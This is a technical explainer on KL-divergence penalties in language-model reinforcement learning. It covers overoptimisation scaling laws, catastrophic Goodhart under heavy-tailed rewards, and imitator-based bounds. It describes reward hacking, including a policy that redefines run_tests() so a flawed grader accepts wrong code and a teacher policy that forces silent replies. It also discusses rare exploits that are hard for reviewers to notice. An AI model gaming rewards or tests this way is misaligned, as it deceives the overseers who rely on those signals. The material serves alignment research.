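In the earlier example with three outputs, β = 2 held the exploit to 0.8% of outputs. If its mistaken reward were 30 instead of 10, the same β would allow it to make up 99.5%. Capping the KL divergence at one nat limits the exploit to about 15.5%, whatever its mistaken reward, because a larger share would exceed the cap.

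But a budget usually applies to the average over prompts, and an average of one nat would let the policy use this exploit every time on about 11% of prompts. The policy will also use the whole budget as long as this raises the proxy reward. The best true reward in the example came at a divergence below 0.1 nats, so a controller with a target of one nat would keep lowering β well past the value that gave that reward.

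Engineers also apply divergence limits after training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller with an initial β between 0.2 and 0.4, then discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20. The stated reason is that, in practice, larger divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

One method adjusts β for each training example. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) works with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. DPO has a β with the same meaning as here. Finding out how another β would behave seems to require training another policy, but the formula for π* offers a shortcut. Dividing β by a number λ raises the factor exp(r/β) to the power λ,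 so the new optimum is proportional to

π_ref · (π*/π_ref)^λ.

The code can estimate this from the outputs of the current policy and the reference model, which DPO already computes, so it can choose a β for each example without running either model again.

### How much divergence a reward model can support

Using a KL target or budget still requires choosing its value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the founding measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with human raters takes far more ratings than a laboratory can easily afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy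 and recorded how the gold score changed.

They optimised with reinforcement learning, using PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Writing d for √KL, they found that the gain in gold score over the initial policy followed

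R = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a sets how fast the gain grows at first, and b sets how fast errors in the proxy reduce it. Each method has its own fitted values. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to outputs that differ from the reward model's training data, where its scores stop tracking the gold score.

The peaks follow by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2b · d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b · log d − b. The peak is therefore at

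d = exp(a/b − 1), or KL = exp[2(a/b − 1)],

and the gain there is b · d. Take a = 1 and b = 0.4 as an illustration. The peak for reinforcement learning is then at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which is a divergence of about 20 nats. The table follows the curve on both sides of it. The unit of gain is one standard deviation of the gold score.

| KL from the initial policy (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|
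| 5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 0.00 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so an engineer who knows the best divergence only to within a factor of two loses little. Stopping at half the best divergence loses 5% of the gain, and going to twice that divergence loses 7%.

Finding the peak to within a factor of two is harder, because its location depends exponentially on a/b. With b = 0.5 the peak would be at 7 nats, and with b = 0.3 it would be at 106. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell steadily as the proxy grew, while a single value of a fitted every proxy size under reinforcement learning. With a better reward model, the peak can therefore come at a much larger divergence, so a budget copied from another project may be far off.

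The best-of-n formula has stronger evidence behind it than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it held. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they say it probably fails close to the initial policy. The gold model is also a reward model, so it may share more errors with the proxies than human judges would.

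A divergence budget also does not carry over from one optimisation method to another. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement and for the same degree of overoptimisation. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, though the larger one started higher and gained less.

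Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs should raise the limit. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the gain. In the illustration, two stages would raise the gain at 20 nats from 1.79 to 3.03. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. On one summarisation dataset, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time, but retraining made little difference on the simpler style tasks.

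### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, using several values of the penalty coefficient β. At any given divergence, a penalised run had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one but the same gold score, so the gap between the two rewards was wider with the penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping an unpenalised run early. Because of these results, they set β to zero in all their main experiments.

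The theory partly explains this. Among all policies at a given divergence, the one with the highest proxy reward is π* for some β. The penalised objective favours such a policy, so a penalised run should gain more proxy reward per nat. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable improvement in the gold score. If a penalised run has a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one at the same divergence, that is therefore not a reliable sign of a better policy.

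If the result held generally, the penalty would be a compute-intensive way to choose a stopping point, since it needs the reference model's probabilities for every sampled token throughout training. Early stopping needs only saved checkpoints and some measure of true reward, such as human ratings of a few hundred outputs from each. But early stopping depends on timing, because without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If the peak in the table came at step 1,000, the policy would reach 80 nats by step 2,000 and lose 38% of the gain. A penalised run that settles before the peak is safer to leave running.

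Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's limit on step size also slows divergence from the initial model. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty need not improve the trade-off between divergence and true reward, but it covers one policy, one proxy and one algorithm. It also used scores averaged over many prompts, and a rare exploit like the one in the three-output example would barely change the average.

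### How the budget grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped, but the coefficients a and b did not change with data size in a clear pattern. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law that accounts for the number of comparisons. Under this law, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

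Their argument uses a simple model in which every possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards gains nothing on average. If the policy may move K nats away from that one, a standard inequality limits its gain to at most

K/t + t · σ²/2

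for every positive t. The smallest value of this bound, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ · √(2K). This accounts for the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw at small divergences.

The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about any others. The best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, no more than σ · √(2 log N) above the mean. Together the two limits give

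gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should grow with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a prompt. A smaller budget leaves some of the available gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. If p were 1, log(pM) would be 6.4 nats for 600 comparisons and 12.6 nats for 300,000. If p were 0.01, both figures would fall by 4.6. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the law is better suited to adjusting a budget that already works than to setting the first one.

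They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they took the highest average gold score over a range of n in best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels contained realistic noise. The experiments therefore support slow, logarithmic growth more firmly than the square root of the logarithm.

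Aouad and colleagues ran these tests without reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n sampling and a direct approximation to π*, which reweights 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by their proxy rewards. Neither method can produce a divergence much above 9 nats, so the tests did not reach the 12.6 nats in the calculation above. Reinforcement learning also uses more divergence for the same improvement, so log(pM) may be too tight a budget for a PPO run. The paper's results do change the advice about data, because the same reward model architecture can support a slightly larger budget when it is trained on more comparisons.

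### Stopping the exploit and the learning together

With a verifier, the trade-off can look quite different. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a deliberately flawed grader. Each problem statement named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the solution, but the grader also accepted a version written by the policy, as long as it ran without an error. An empty test function therefore earned 3 points, the same as a correct solution. The researchers counted an answer as reward hacking if it defined its own run_tests() and its solution was wrong.

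The experiment compared training without a penalty, training with an ordinary KL penalty at a weight of 0.05, and training with a variant at the same weight that measures divergence without the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes each problem). The table shows results, in percent, under the system prompt used in training and under one that forbids reward hacking.

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, forbidding prompt | Hacking, forbidding prompt |
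|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| KL without the system prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 | 44.9 | 0.0 |

The ordinary penalty removed the exploit, but it also removed most of the improvement. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under all four system prompts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change to the policy.

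The evidence that the penalty reduced hacking is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced accuracy. Hacking fell from about 50% to zero, which is far outside the variation between runs. But under the training prompt, the accuracy of the unpenalised runs varied by 6.3 points either way, more than the 4.7-point drop that the penalty appears to have caused. With no system prompt, unpenalised training did not improve accuracy, so there was no gain for the penalty to reduce. The comparison also includes only one weight for the ordinary penalty. Zhao and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 1 for their variant and found that 0.01 was enough to keep hacking at 0.7% or less under ordinary prompts, while larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. A weaker ordinary penalty might also have kept more of the accuracy gain.

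It is surprising that a weight of 0.05 worked, because at that β a reward of 3 points offsets 60 nats of divergence, and a short test function probably adds much less. By the formula for π*, an ideal optimiser would still exploit the grader on problems it could not solve. More likely, the penalty kept the policy from discovering the exploit during the run's 200 updates. If so, the policy could still discover it in a longer run at the same β.

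### Recipes with and without a penalty in 2026

DAPO, an open training system from 2025, was an early recipe without a KL penalty. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing the KL term from the reasoning stage of training to speed up improvement. That stage uses pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics, science, code and tool use. The report's setting β = 2 bounds the ratio between the probabilities that the training software and the generating software give to the same token, and is not the strength of a KL penalty. The update ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside the range from one half to two.

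The evidence on whether Moonshot AI's Kimi models are trained with a KL penalty is second-hand, and accounts disagree. Lambert reports that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, but also describes a Kimi rule that ignores tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since the policy generated them. This rule limits drift between updates but does not keep the policy near its starting model, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a KL term.

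The best-documented case is the terminal-agent recipe in *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Without a penalty, runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The team made training more stable by using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, sampling 32 outputs per problem instead of 8, and making the machines that ran the agents' commands more reliable. With more reliable machines alone, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000.

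These fixes suggest that the collapses had little to do with distance from the starting model. Lambert, a co-author of the recipe, gives a similar diagnosis. Instability in these runs increased when an agent took more than ten turns and was absent below five. Over long tasks, small numerical differences between the generating and training software can accumulate. A penalty measured from the starting model addresses that problem only indirectly.

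Ivison and colleagues also worked on the verifiers. They had another language model review 14,601 automatically generated tasks, and it judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% gave away the answer. They repaired most of these and discarded the rest. Training on the repaired set raised the score on one benchmark of terminal tasks from 59.8% to 65.6%, and on a harder one from 27.3% to 29.6%, though the second difference is within the margin of error. They think the policy learned fewer shortcuts. A recipe without a penalty depends heavily on repairing verifiers, because nothing in its objective discourages an exploit that the verifier accepts.

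Some runs need a penalty, even if it is very small. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to train models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos. Other work had recommended removing the penalty, but they found that training easily collapsed at β = 0 and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Liao and colleagues suggest that the type of task may be the reason. Another possible reason is that when every output for a prompt gets the same reward, GRPO's reward term vanishes and only the KL term, however small, influences the update.

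A penalty with β = 0.0001 can stabilise training, but it offers almost no protection against exploitation, because one unit of reward offsets 10,000 nats of KL divergence. Liao and colleagues saw their model collect the reward for correct formatting while leaving out the observations the format was meant to contain. An engineer who keeps a small β for stability therefore needs a separate defence against exploits.

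## Exploits that cost little divergence

A stronger penalty stops an exploit only if the exploit needs a lot of divergence, and some need very little. A policy can produce outputs that mistakenly receive enormous rewards so rarely that its average divergence barely changes. It can also switch to a simple pattern of behavior that is improbable but possible under the reference policy, in which case nearly all of the resulting divergence occurs at the moment of switching.

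### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

In the earlier example with three outputs, the policy that always writes the exploit had a divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a divergence of only 0.036 nats and still gains about 0.09 units of proxy reward. If the exploit's mistaken reward were 1,000 instead of 10, this policy would gain about 10 units at the same divergence.

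In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this trade has no limit for some reward distributions. The result depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly high rewards become rare among the reference policy's outputs. Let P(R > t) be the probability that an output from the reference policy has a proxy reward R above t. The tail is light if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(st) · P(R > t) goes to infinity for every positive s.

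Their first theorem applies when the reward under the reference distribution has a heavy tail and a finite mean. For any reward M, however large, and any positive ε, however small, there is then a distribution with a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

The proof constructs such a distribution. Pick a threshold t and let q = P(R > t). Multiply the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold by one common factor, so that their total rises from q to c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. Each of the favoured outputs has a reward above t, so together they contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the mean. The divergence is at most about

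(c/t) · log(1/q).

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this KL divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The contribution to the mean stays at least c, and c can be any number.

Suppose P(R > t) = 1/t², and take c = 10 and t = 10,000. Outputs above the threshold have a reference probability of one in a hundred million, and the new policy produces them once in a thousand. The divergence is

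0.001 · ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

The mean reward rises by at least 10, and in fact by about 20, because the average reward above t is 2t for this distribution. Canceling even a gain of 10 would require a β of about 950, and that β would be too small at a higher threshold.

The next table repeats the calculation for three tails. Each entry is the divergence, in nats, of a policy that produces rewards above t with probability 10/t.

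| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Tail 1/t² | Exponential tail, e^(−t) | Bell curve, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

With the exponential tail, the divergence required settles at one nat per unit of reward, so for any β above 1 the penalty for the move exceeds the gain. With the bell curve, relying on rare extremes is hopeless. Shifting the whole distribution raises the mean by 10 with the least divergence, and even that takes 50 nats.

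Kwa and colleagues prove the matching result for light tails: a limit on the divergence also limits the mean reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. One way to see this is a standard inequality, which also lies behind the square-root law that Aouad and colleagues derived for preference data. For every positive s,

mean reward ≤ [KL + log E_ref(exp(s · R))] / s,

where E_ref is the average over the reference's outputs. With a light tail, that average is finite for some s, and the inequality gives a real limit. With a heavy tail it is infinite for every s. Setting s = 1/β turns the same average into Z, the normalising constant in the formula for the best policy π*. So with a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, π* does not exist, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

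Another theorem extends the result from reward distributions to language models. The construction multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between their reward distributions. A language model can also represent any distribution over whole texts by generating them one token at a time.

Write the proxy reward as R = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V is light-tailed and the divergence is close to zero, the light-tail theorem keeps the mean of V close to its value under the reference. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The guarantee does not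 cover a heavy-tailed V, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, their forum post that preceded the paper, warns that such a reward could even fall without limit, as it might if a few outputs did immense harm.

### Light tails and dependent errors

If X and V are both light-tailed and also independent, the penalty behaves as one would hope. The factor exp(R/β) splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so the optimal policy favours high true rewards exactly as it would if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that when V has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as β falls towards zero. (With an exactly exponential tail, this works only while β is large enough for Z to be finite.)

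Kwa and colleagues found the same division between heavy and light tails when they replaced KL divergence with a model of optimisation that keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. In most settings, they gave the true reward twice the standard deviation of the error. With a bell-shaped error, the true reward of the chosen sample kept rising. With two common kinds of heavy-tailed error, it peaked at n of about 100 to 1,000 in five of six settings and then declined. Those values of n correspond to a KL divergence of only 3.6 to 5.9 nats.

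The weak assumption is independence, because a reward model's largest errors are likely to fall on particular kinds of output, often bad ones, as in the three-output example. Kwa and colleagues give a case where the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward V, but only outputs of middling quality, with V between −1 and 1, have any error. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the true reward at 0. It should be 1, because a higher V still raises the proxy score within the middling group, but in either case the true reward stops growing.

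Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence directly. If V and X follow a joint bell curve with variances a and b and covariance c, then among outputs with a proxy reward above a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They conclude that light-tailed error remains harmless even when it depends on the true reward, provided the true reward varies more than the error does. If the error instead has twice the standard deviation of the true reward and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each extra unit of proxy reward lowers the true reward by 0.25 units. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors fall on the worst outputs and optimisation pushes the true reward to its minimum.

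Kwa and colleagues also attribute the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between a reward model's error and the true reward, because the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors instead. With light tails, exploitation therefore requires a minimum amount of divergence, but a policy that is allowed to diverge enough can still lower the true reward.

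### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts and the Pythia model's scores for random tokens were both close to a bell curve. An outlier made the shape of Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous. The Llama result matters most because a real reference policy writes text, not random tokens.

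Two papers from 2026 provide similar evidence. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tails of reward distributions for various prompts and models closely matched a truncated bell curve, even where the rest of the distribution was irregular. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

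But the shape of a tail is difficult to estimate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or check whether their estimates were stable. Zhou used a toxicity classifier and a tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavier one. Adding noise to a model seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. The large index values, between 0.9 and 1.2, came from the classifier's upper limit of 1. After Zhou converted the classifier's probabilities to an unbounded scale, all four models had light tails.

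A more basic limitation of sampling is that it can miss a rare exploit that isn't part of a smooth tail. If the tail followed 1/t², a sample of 16,000 would typically include a reward above 100, which would be easy to notice. But suppose one strange output has a reference probability of one in a hundred million and a reward of 10,000, while every other reward follows a bell curve. The sample would almost certainly miss that output, and the policy could still gain 10 units of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats.

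Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for such outputs, using an automated method originally developed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.2377, against an average of 0.3329 for Llama's ordinary texts, and its log-probability under Llama was −1339.70. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a divergence of

0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats.

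The gain would be 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019. The paper gives 0.02571, which comes from adding the two rewards instead of subtracting them, but the gain is tiny either way. With the same 13.35 nats of divergence, a policy could produce only the best one in 630,000 of its ordinary outputs.

This is good evidence that the sequences the search found are useless to a policy under a KL penalty, but weaker evidence that no low-divergence exploit exists. The search selected for high reward without also requiring a reasonable probability. An exploit in fluent text with a log-probability of −20 would add only 0.15 nats of divergence if the policy produced it at the same 1% rate.

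To study heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO and a KL penalty with β = 1, and raised each proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but stretches the extreme scores, so at the eighth power a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561. They used a stronger reward model's score in place of the true reward. As the policy moved away from the reference, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. A different divergence that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily prevented the collapse. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause than the theory suggests, because inflating the rewards at a fixed β also weakens the penalty relative to them.

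In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the rewards unaltered and trained a policy directly to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the reward distribution grew heavier during training, and an independent reward model's score again rose and then fell. This does not contradict the earlier tests, because the theorems concern the tail under the reference policy. But an engineer who checks the tail only before training could miss a problem that develops during training.

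### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorems establish that policies with huge proxy rewards and tiny divergences exist. Kwa and colleagues add that these are one family of high-scoring policies among many, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case the true reward could also improve.

An exploit also has to appear among the sampled outputs before training can reinforce it. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million outputs in their run, so an exploit with a probability of one in a hundred million per output would appear 0.02 times on average. An exploit is much easier to find when milder versions of it also score well, because training can then approach it in steps.

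Kwa and colleagues demonstrated a case of this kind by training Pythia 1B with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and created a proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. An adaptive controller targeted a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the policy produced reasonable text with unusually many instances of "the". Later, its completions were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The experiment confirms that a KL controller can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, though the late outputs were far from the nearly invisible exploit in the proof. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the size of rewards would have prevented this result.

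*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* originally described such a policy as impossible to distinguish from the reference by watching its actions. In the example above, a reviewer who reads 200 outputs has only an 18% chance of seeing one that occurs once in a thousand. A commenter on the forum objected that the policy must produce these outputs during training to learn them, and that rewards large enough to alter the policy despite being so rare would be obvious outliers. The author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining concern was that, under future training methods, a policy might pursue high rewards in situations it had never met in training, or might learn in ways that people cannot inspect.

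The objection seems right for current methods, so a simple precaution is to log the largest rewards in each batch and read the outputs that earned them. The mean reward and mean divergence can both hide a rare exploit.

Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy with a fixed KL budget that can adjust the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the budget is used up, the policy can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or by giving up quality. When the proxy reward is already large, giving up quality sacrifices less of it. They therefore expect the true reward to end up near its starting level, although this is a toy model, not a theorem.

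If a verifier's reward is always 0 or 1, a policy can't raise its mean reward through rare, extremely high rewards. A divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.07. An exploit of a bounded reward must happen often to raise the mean much, so it can require little divergence only if the reference policy already gives it a fair probability.

### Closeness to an imitator

A reference policy for a language model is largely a predictor of human text. Engineers trust it because they trust people not to do certain things. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to the predictor does not guarantee that it stays close to the people, as engineers hope it will.

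Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a probability of 1%. Training minimises the divergence KL(person‖imitator), which averages over what the person does. This divergence is only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. A policy that matches the imitator, taking the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because the person never takes the action. A policy that always takes it is only ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator.

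In an unfamiliar situation, even a careful imitator has to leave some probability for actions the person it imitates would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. A policy trained on a flawed reward can exploit that probability, just as it could exploit the wide distributions that Rudner and colleagues recommend for robots in unfamiliar states.

### How a simple policy stays close to the imitator

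Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how cheap this misuse can be for an idealised imitator. The imitator considers every possible computer program that predicts the next action and starts by giving each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Short programs therefore start with the most weight. As the imitator observes the trusted person, it raises the weight of programs that predicted well. Its own prediction is the weighted average

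ξ(action) = Σ w(ν) · ν(action),

where ν is one of the programs and w(ν) is its current weight. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

Let E be an event that has never happened before and is simple to describe. Here π* is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward from the moment E occurs. The argument has four steps.

1. For every program ν, construct a second program ν′ that behaves exactly like ν until E happens and then follows π*.
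2. The extra instructions have a length of Δ bits. They have to describe E, the reward, and a number that fixes how close to the maximum π* must get, along with a constant amount of code for the search. So the starting weight of ν′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
3. Before E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions. No amount of data from that period can change the ratio of their weights.
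4. When E happens, programs that follow π* therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and so ξ(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π*(actions) for every sequence of actions.

The ratio π*/ξ is then never larger than 2^Δ, which gives

KL(π*‖ξ) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats.

(The paper gives the looser limit Δ/ln 2.) If the description takes 30 bits, for example, the policy can follow π* for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of no more than 21 nats. The limit does not depend on how long that is or on how the trusted people behave.

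The policy can imitate ξ without incurring any KL penalty until a suitable event occurs, then use its whole divergence budget. More training data helps only by using up simple events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. For example, "step number one trillion" is a very short description of an event that has not yet happened.

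The theorem is less alarming for present systems once its constants are taken into account. A budget of 20 nats corresponds to a program of 29 bits, and a program that searches for high-reward plans would need many more. For a 1,000-bit program the limit is 693 nats, which would be a very loose budget for one chatbot reply but is less than 0.001 nats per action when spread over a million actions. The theorem therefore matters most for agents that run for a long time under a limit on average divergence. Cohen and colleagues describe the idealised imitator as the main limitation of their negative result, and they ran an experiment to test whether a real language model also tends not to rule out simple behaviour.

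### A teacher that stopped talking

In the experiment, a policy played a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, before any reinforcement learning, played the student and was also the teacher's reference policy. A classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply between 0 and 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

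Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty but could not find a coefficient that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. They therefore built the network so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set limit, which they raised gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats.

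The policy, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages because the student tended to reply with empty messages, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more replies, each with its own reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher could get both sides to send empty messages early in the conversation, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it used almost the whole budget trying and had moderate success.

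Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. Once a transcript contains several, a language model predicts more of them, so continuing adds little. Suppose the reference model gives the first empty message a probability of 5%, the second 20%, the third 50%, and each later one 99%. The first three add 5.3 nats in total, and the next hundred together add 1 nat.

Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy named first.

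| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat policy against reference | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| 20-nat policy against reference | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7 | 14.3 |

The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points, so the decline is clear. Both budgets were large enough to make the teacher worse than the untrained model, and the larger one made it worse than the smaller one did.

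With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can do in every conversation something that the reference does in only one of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often human teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence, but they doubt that even one in 22,000 would. If they are right, the policy was further from human teachers than from the model trained to imitate human text, as the simple example with the 1% action would suggest.

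The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on the best strategy being simple because it is the best. Silence was simple and probably the best strategy for this reward, but it was simple for other reasons. The experiment also covered only one task, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because it had learned too little. It still clearly shows a modest KL budget failing to prevent a bad and very simple behaviour under a bounded reward.

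### Total and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens without changing the total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though a lower average might be expected to make the teacher behave more normally. The switch added to the divergence only once, and the policy then had more of the conversation in which to benefit.

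Budgets of 20 nats over 512 tokens and 10 nats over 256 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the teacher with the larger total budget was silent far more often. The per-token average therefore does not show how drastically a policy can change. Cohen and colleagues advise engineers to consider total divergence. For an agent, the relevant total covers the whole task, not each message.

A commenter on the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* made a similar point informally, saying that the penalty keeps individual sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can write beautiful paragraphs that lead to blatant reward exploitation. The choice of plan does add to total divergence, but only once, however long the plan takes to carry out.

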